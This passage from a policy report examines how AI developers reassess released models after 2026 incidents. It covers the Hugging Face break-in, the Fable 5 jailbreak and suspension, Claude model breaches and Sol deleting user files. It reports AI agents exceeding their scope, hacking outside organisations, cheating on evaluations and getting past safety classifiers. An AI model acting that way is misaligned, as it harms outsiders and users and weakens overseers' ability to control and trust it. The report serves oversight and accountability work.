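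Evaluators also need to know what the developer knows about the model. Under METR's template, the developer tells them whether it spent at least one person-week on elicitation for complex tasks, whether training may have suppressed a relevant ability, and whether it has seen the model underperform on purpose. It also discloses any tool or setting the evaluators lack that makes the model much more capable. If ARC Prize had received such a disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have avoided the misleadingly low scores.

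A second assessment may be the most dangerous test a developer runs on a model, because it combines the best available attack software with long working times and no safeguards. The UK institute's runs in July ended in unsanctioned actions against outsiders. OpenAI responded by promising to convene national institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on safer ways to run such tests. Testers should check their containment before switching off the safeguards.

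### From the result to an action

The company's usual decision-makers then choose among five outcomes, which they can combine.

| Outcome | When it fits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unchanged | The attack fails under fair conditions, or shows only what the developer already knew | Record the new evidence and correct any overconfident claim |
| Safeguards strengthened | The developer knew about the ability, but attackers can reach it too easily | Repair the safeguard and have someone else attack the repair |
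| Threshold declared reached | The model does what the threshold describes, or the developer can no longer rule it out | Apply the safeguards for that level and show that they work |
| Access restricted | Those safeguards aren't ready, or don't hold against the general public | Limit the ability, or the whole model, to vetted users |
| Model withdrawn | No restriction makes the remaining risk acceptable | Remove the model and move customers to another |

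Suppose that in the university example, the model still takes over the network in four of 20 attempts after staff install the missing update. The developer should probably declare that the model has reached the threshold. Ordinary customers could keep using the model if the developer shows that its refusals and monitoring meet the higher standard, because nothing in the report suggests that those safeguards failed.

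Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards but did not change its assessment of the model's abilities. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it judged that the Amazon researchers had got past the classifiers only within that margin. On that view, the fix was not very urgent. The US testing centre CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

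The developer should add the result to the system card even when the original finding stands. The entry should include the versions tested and the number of attempts, so that outsiders can compare a later report with the result.

### Which deployment corrections developers have used

O'Brien and his colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called their measures "deployment corrections" and sorted them into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on what it can do, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. In 2023 there was little experience to draw on. *Deployment Corrections* cites two early cases, in which Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) still found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind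 and OpenAI had no detailed plan for incidents after release.

Developers have since used most of these measures. They routinely ban accounts, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case, and they also limit access to approved users. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users. Anthropic restored the less protected Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first. Developers also use classifiers that block dangerous output to limit what a model can do. Anthropic now sets a finer limit for Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them.

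When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let many subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, but gave no safety reason. Limiting how often people can use a model would still make sense against an attack that needs hundreds of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 200 attempts to 20 lowers the chance of at least one success from 98% to 33%, provided the attacker can't open more accounts.

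Shutdown has also happened, but the Fable suspension followed a government order that Anthropic opposed. Many of the other restrictions were in place at launch, before any new evidence arrived. So there is more evidence that developers can restrict a model than that they will do so voluntarily after reassessing it.

### The cost to people who depend on the model

Suddenly shutting down a model can break the products customers have built on it. O'Brien and his colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths, and that the problem grows as more people adopt a model for more sensitive work. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, and the company's other models stayed available. Some customers still wanted their money back, and ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports that Anthropic offered a prorated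 refund. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be far harder.

Developers have to prepare much of the remedy before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that they work out a fallback with customers whose work is critical to safety, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and contact those customers first when something goes wrong. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict the model, and any guarantee of uninterrupted service should exempt such restrictions. Otherwise, the developer may feel pressed to restore a dangerous model early.

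Restricting a model one ability at a time disrupts users even less. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a weaker model, so that people could use Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. A developer with a worrying new finding after release could widen a block like this for a few weeks, then narrow it as the results come in.

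According to Anthropic, the restricted Fable was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the people with the best reason to want its biology abilities lost them. Anthropic has since set up an access programme for biology, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a small university laboratory may find it harder than a large drug company to prove that it does.

To restrict only some users, a developer must know who its users are. If Anthropic had already verified the nationality of some users, it might not have had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. But attackers can steal the accounts of approved users. In one scenario in the 2023 proposal, the company considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts and shuts the model down completely.

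### When the weights are public

Hardly any of this works for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or control how people use them. O'Brien and his colleagues excluded these models from their proposal because the measures would be largely unenforceable.

A reassessment is still worthwhile because the developer and others can act on it. The developer can restrict its own hosted version, stop offering the download, warn the makers of vulnerable software, tell governments what the model can do, and withhold the next model. Other developers may also need the result. In the same 2023 scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a closed model's filters, and the closed model has to come off the market. Its developer then gets a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better defences.

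A developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to put most of the protection in place before release. It should test the model with the safeguards removed and after fine-tuning, since users can do both. It also needs a wider safety margin, because it can't respond if someone later finds a better way to misuse the model. Offering the model only as a hosted service for the first few months would let the developer collect reports from real use while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

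Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict models before releasing them. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without such measures. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and the model still beat its predecessor, so the filtering only slowed the growth in hacking ability. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent also reduced its new model's cyber functions and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. It also cites CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

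DeepSeek's written policy goes further. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the policy, published on 3 December 2026, sorts models into three levels in each of four fields of risk. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best existing open model after routine tests. A model that matches or beats the best open model but falls short of the frontier needs a further analysis against fixed "red lines". If a model reaches the frontier in any field, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless that analysis shows a sufficient safety margin. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, DeepSeek could instead delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. DeepSeek would judge its hosted service separately.

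DeepSeek's policy addresses the right problem, but its levels depend on what other companies have released. A model at the top level in December could drop to the middle level by summer because rival models improved, even though it could still do just as much harm. The policy also disappeared from DeepSeek's website the day after publication, so it is unclear whether the company still stands by it.

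Many open models may have no first assessment to reopen. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Some of the others may have had unpublished tests. But an outside team that finds a dangerous ability in one of them will have no published result to compare with its own, and may have to do the first assessment itself.

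## Following the incidents of 2026 from first signal to reassessment

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers. For each incident, a reviewer needs to know what happened, when the developer found out, when it told the public, what it restricted in the meantime, whether it made a new finding about the model's capabilities, and what it published afterwards.

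What an incident shows about the model also depends on whether it happened in public use or in a test. An incident in public use shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Testers often switch the safeguards off, so an incident during a test is better evidence of what the model can do and tends to do, but weaker evidence of what customers will see.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the break-in, and OpenAI never intended to release that model. But some of the agents ran on Sol itself, which customers had just begun to use.

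The agents were looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer they needed to submit, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in didn't raise their scores. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will stop once it has what its task requires.

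When OpenAI knew depends on which of its staff one asks about.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert about activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
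| 5 July | Responders found that a shared internal service had been compromised | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in that Hugging Face had announced the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials in its own investigation matched those in Hugging Face's | Told Hugging Face |
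| 21 July | | Told the public |

OpenAI told the public a day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents behaving this way. It has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although OpenAI already knew what behaviour to look for when it made the estimate. An alert alone is also not enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rules that OpenAI is adding to its incident plan are probably more useful. They will define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

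By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of internal models behind the break-in. Two days later it stopped training and running the model most responsible, along with models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. Even a company that wants to withdraw a model can take days to find every copy, so it needs an up-to-date list of copies before an incident.

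OpenAI kept Sol available to customers. The Sol agents in the test had run without the protections that customers' versions have, and OpenAI later wrote that retrospective tests indicated those protections would have prevented the incident. This is a reasonable argument for leaving customers' access unchanged, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had judged Sol's abilities correctly.

### Whether OpenAI revisited its finding on Sol

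OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It reported that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in tests could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Two days later, agents that nobody was directing were inside another company's production systems. OpenAI's technical report concluded that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" in its definition of the Critical threshold, so the incident bears directly on the claim in the system card.

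Sol's part in the break-in was limited, though. One Sol agent repeated an attack that other agents had already worked out and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. It obtained some information about that machine, but its attempts to go further failed. A second agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows. The Critical threshold requires new exploits or new attack strategies, so repeating another agent's attack falls well short of it.

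However, an attacker can run many copies of Sol and let them share notes, so what Sol can do in a group also matters. A good retest would give a group of Sol agents a shared notebook and a new hardened target, with no help from the stronger internal model. If they failed, OpenAI would have much better grounds for leaving Sol at High.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI made several statements that bear on Sol's rating, but none contains a new capability finding for Sol. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that abilities seen in British government tests also applied in the real world. A week later it promised to take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the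 company had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical, which repeats the release finding and mentions no new test. On 26 August OpenAI reported that the investigation and the repairs had been through its governance process, but did not report a decision about Sol's level.

OpenAI collected new evidence about Sol's abilities in order to assess Astra. It built a benchmark from 20 serious browser flaws that had only recently become public, and ran Sol on it for comparison. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and used far fewer output tokens. The Safety Advisory Group could have used the same results to confirm or revise Sol's rating. In December, five months after the incident, Sol never succeeded on the hardest British cyber range, which suggests that its High rating was probably right but doesn't show that anyone rechecked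 it.

The evidence about Sol's propensities was stronger. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user wanted, although this remained rare. By the time OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, METR had also found that Sol attempted to cheat more often than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, so METR considered Sol's performance scores almost worthless. This also matters for the capability finding, because a score obtained by cheating doesn't show whether the model could do the task honestly.

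OpenAI did retest this tendency by setting traps around the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in. Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the traps in 56% of cases, compared with 48% in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their scope. Both figures measure how readily Sol crosses a boundary, not how well it can attack a hardened target afterwards.

### The finding on Astra and the August pause

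OpenAI's finding on Astra came from tests in which experts watched the model discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI described this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as separate developments, and said that Astra took no part in the break-in. A different internal model from the same family regained control of an internal OpenAI service on 19 July, but OpenAI treats that episode as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The Astra finding therefore does not replace a reassessment of Sol.

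On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI gave the incident more weight, writing that it had paused after the break-in to strengthen its training systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

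The pause gave OpenAI time to protect future models, and Sol's customers would not have noticed it. But OpenAI also strengthened its internal safeguards for models at least as capable as Sol by requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. It announced no change to Sol's rating. That was a sensible response to an incident inside its own laboratory, but a reviewer still needs to know whether OpenAI thought Sol was more dangerous than it had believed on 9 July, or only that OpenAI's own test environment was less secure than it had believed.

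### Fable 5 and deleted files in public use

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, the government issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend both models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic told the public on the day it received the order.

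Anthropic's statements do not include the date it first learned of the jailbreak, but it had reviewed a demonstration by the evening of 12 June. In its statement that day, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. After Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models and trained a new classifier, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

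Anthropic did not publish a new capability finding, but that omission is easier to defend here than in Sol's case. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, Anthropic already knew that Fable 5 would have dangerous cyber abilities without its safeguards. The report raised the question of how much of Mythos 5's ability an attacker could reach through Fable 5, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addressed it.

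Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days after it found a few minor flaws, while Sol stayed on sale even after agents running on it had accessed another company's private data. The difference arose mainly from who made the decision. The US government in effect forced the suspension of Fable 5. No government intervened in the same way over Sol, so OpenAI applied its own judgement about its safeguards. The severity of an interim measure is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence of a dangerous capability.

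OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports that Sol also deleted users' files and whole databases without permission. It is an entry in a public incident database, dated three days after the system card. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish how often the deletions happened.

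OpenAI had tested for this before release. It had relied on extra instructions telling earlier models to be careful with users' data. For GPT-5.6 it trained the caution into the model instead, and Sol's score for avoiding overwrites was slightly lower than its predecessor's. Customers' reports directly test that decision. OpenAI should collect the failed tasks, run them with and without the old instructions, and restore the instructions if they help. None of this requires a new finding about hacking or biology, because deleting a database takes very little skill.

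### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that they occurred during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems.

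Like the Hugging Face case, these incidents happened in tests, but they also matter for models that people use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so Mythos 5's behaviour in those tests is also evidence of what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. An assessor who had closed the Fable 5 case on 1 July should have reread it on 30 July, because the evidence for closing it came from easy tasks, while these incidents involved real organisations.

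*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the changes Anthropic had made over the previous month. Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also planned to work with METR on an independent review. These measures reduce the chance that another test will harm outsiders. To learn whether Anthropic had underestimated the models, the review would have to compare their behavior in the three incidents with Anthropic's claims about them at release.

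In the Medicare case, a portal of the US government's health insurance programme for older people was accessed on 18 June, and the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. The deadlines in the EU Code and in California's law start when a developer becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. An 84-day gap could mean that a developer kept quiet for 12 weeks, or that it found the incident in September and reported it at once. Developers should publish the date of discovery as well as the date of the event, because nobody can judge the delay without both.

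The full 84 days matter to the government either way. If it keeps access logs for only 60 days, it may no longer be able to find out what the intruder read.

### The cases compared

In the table, "not found" means that the developer's published accounts contain no such entry. A dash leaves the point open.

| Event | Developer knew | Disclosed | Interim measure | New capability finding | Published update |
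|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July (internal test) | Early signs from late May; connection made on 20 July | 21 July | Test stopped, internal model shut down; Sol stayed on sale | Not found for Sol | Technical report, 26 August |
| Three breaches by Claude models, from April (tests) | — | 30 July | Halt to external cyber evaluations; pause in riskier training | — | Post, 31 August |
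| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June (public use) | By 12 June; exact date not found | 12 June | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not found; comparison with weaker models | Post, 30 June |
| Access to a Medicare portal, 18 June | — | Government told on 10 September | — | — | — |

### What changed later in the year

In early September, OpenAI had to explain another incident, in which agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that this case fits neither cleanly. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI agreed that it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks.

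A useful disclosure framework would consider what the model did as well as how much harm followed. Staff can often establish within hours that an agent used an outside system without permission, but may need months to measure the damage. The escalation triggers that OpenAI planned after the Hugging Face incident cover model behaviour, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If OpenAI used the same list to decide what to disclose, the public would hear about a case like the wiki even if its exact harm was unknown.

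OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, instead describes a research model in training that gained limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident showed that the August repairs had left a gap, but the pause was not a reassessment of a released model, because the model involved was not on sale.

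OpenAI has also built a system that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of receiving an order. This would have shortened the response in July, but the delay on 27 June came from a decision to let the test continue. In August, OpenAI promised to publish more about its monitoring, and it wrote about it again in an October post.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and public release. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, trains frontier models without live internet access, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These changes are substantial for new models, but a released model has already reached the last stage, so this process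 does not trigger another review. OpenAI could fill this gap by sending a model back to the previous stage's review after a serious incident.

The pauses put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and it doesn't know whether its competitors would also pause. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that, in an essay of 30 November, the company said the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position and called for shared standards. OpenAI also proposed basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This measure would be hard to manipulate by choosing tasks cleverly. But a model's perplexity on a given text changes only if its weights do, so measuring it could never reveal that outsiders had found a better way to use a released model. Developers would still need the "other evaluations" that OpenAI wants to use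 alongside it.

### How an outsider can check that a reassessment took place

Companies often respond to an incident with a long post about everything they have improved. To find out whether the company reassessed the model, a reader has to sort the statements in the post by what each one could prove.

| What the developer published | What an outsider can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The release finding, repeated | The developer has not announced a change | OpenAI on Sol, 7 August |
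| A new or repaired safeguard | The developer acted on a risk, but may not have tested the model's ability | Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, and its response to GTG-1002 |
| A new test of behaviour | The developer rechecked what the model tends to do | The 56% result for Sol |
| A new test of ability | The developer has fresh evidence for a capability finding | Sol on the recent browser flaws |
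| A dated decision on the finding, with reasons | The developer reassessed the model's capabilities | Not found for Sol or Fable 5 |

The system card is the best place to start, because OpenAI adds dated entries to it after release. On 3 August it added results on prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in material it reads) to Sol's card. On 22 September it noted in Astra's card that it had updated some alignment tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions. A reader who saves the card on release day can compare it with later versions to see whether the rating, the tests or only the wording has changed.

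Readers can also check the next model's system card, which may include a newer score for the older model because OpenAI compares new models with recent versions of older ones. If that score is much higher than the original, there is good reason to ask whether the old finding still holds. But OpenAI warns that the versions and some tests may differ, and either could explain a higher score.

Other organisations can confirm parts of the account. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Both companies had also traced the activity to the same outside account. They were therefore very likely investigating the same attack. But Hugging Face only saw what the agents did on its own systems, so it can't confirm what OpenAI's Safety Advisory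 Group decided about Sol.

Governments may be able to check more than the public can. Anthropic has promised that when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will notify the US government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give the government its threat-intelligence reports before publishing them. The EU's AI Office can compare successive Model Reports, and auditors under some state laws may check whether a company kept to its own framework. None of these bodies has to publish everything it sees.

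Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could observe the decision more closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported in September that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment.

To help with reassessment, these evaluators need access to incident records for released models and to the deliberations about capability findings. An evaluator who tests only unreleased models would have had no reason to open the alert of 27 June or to ask what it meant for Sol. Evaluators should also be free to publish a disagreement without the company's approval, because otherwise the public would have to rely on the company's account of what they thought.

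### What companies still withhold

The most important missing document in the Hugging Face case is the record of what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided about Sol. It would show whether the group considered the release finding, which evidence it used and whether any member disagreed. OpenAI promised a review under the Preparedness Framework, so some record should exist. Even a two-sentence summary would show what the group decided, including whether it saw no reason to change the rating.

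Outsiders also lack the full transcripts. OpenAI published selected excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning, some of which show agents refusing to take part. The excerpts are informative, but readers can't tell from them how common refusals were or how much Sol contributed to the group's plans. METR and Redwood Research saw much more. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish working attack methods, but it could still publish a count of the important steps by model and identify which ones Sol discovered and which it copied.

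The published figures often lack the details needed to interpret them. OpenAI's September post gives Sol's rate as 56% but omits the number of tests. If 14 of 25 tests were failures, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 35% and 76%. With 1,000 tests, the range would be about six percentage points wide. Anthropic helpfully names the weaker models that repeated Fable 5's results, but its post does not include the tasks, so others cannot repeat the comparison from the post alone.

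Companies are also reluctant to say when they first knew of a problem. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident is unusually candid because it includes the warnings that staff missed as well as the alert that finally worked. Anthropic's posts on Fable 5 begin with the government's order and leave out whatever Anthropic knew before then. Disclosing when it first knew can embarrass a company, but it also lets outsiders tell whether the company was slow to investigate or slow to disclose, which need different remedies.
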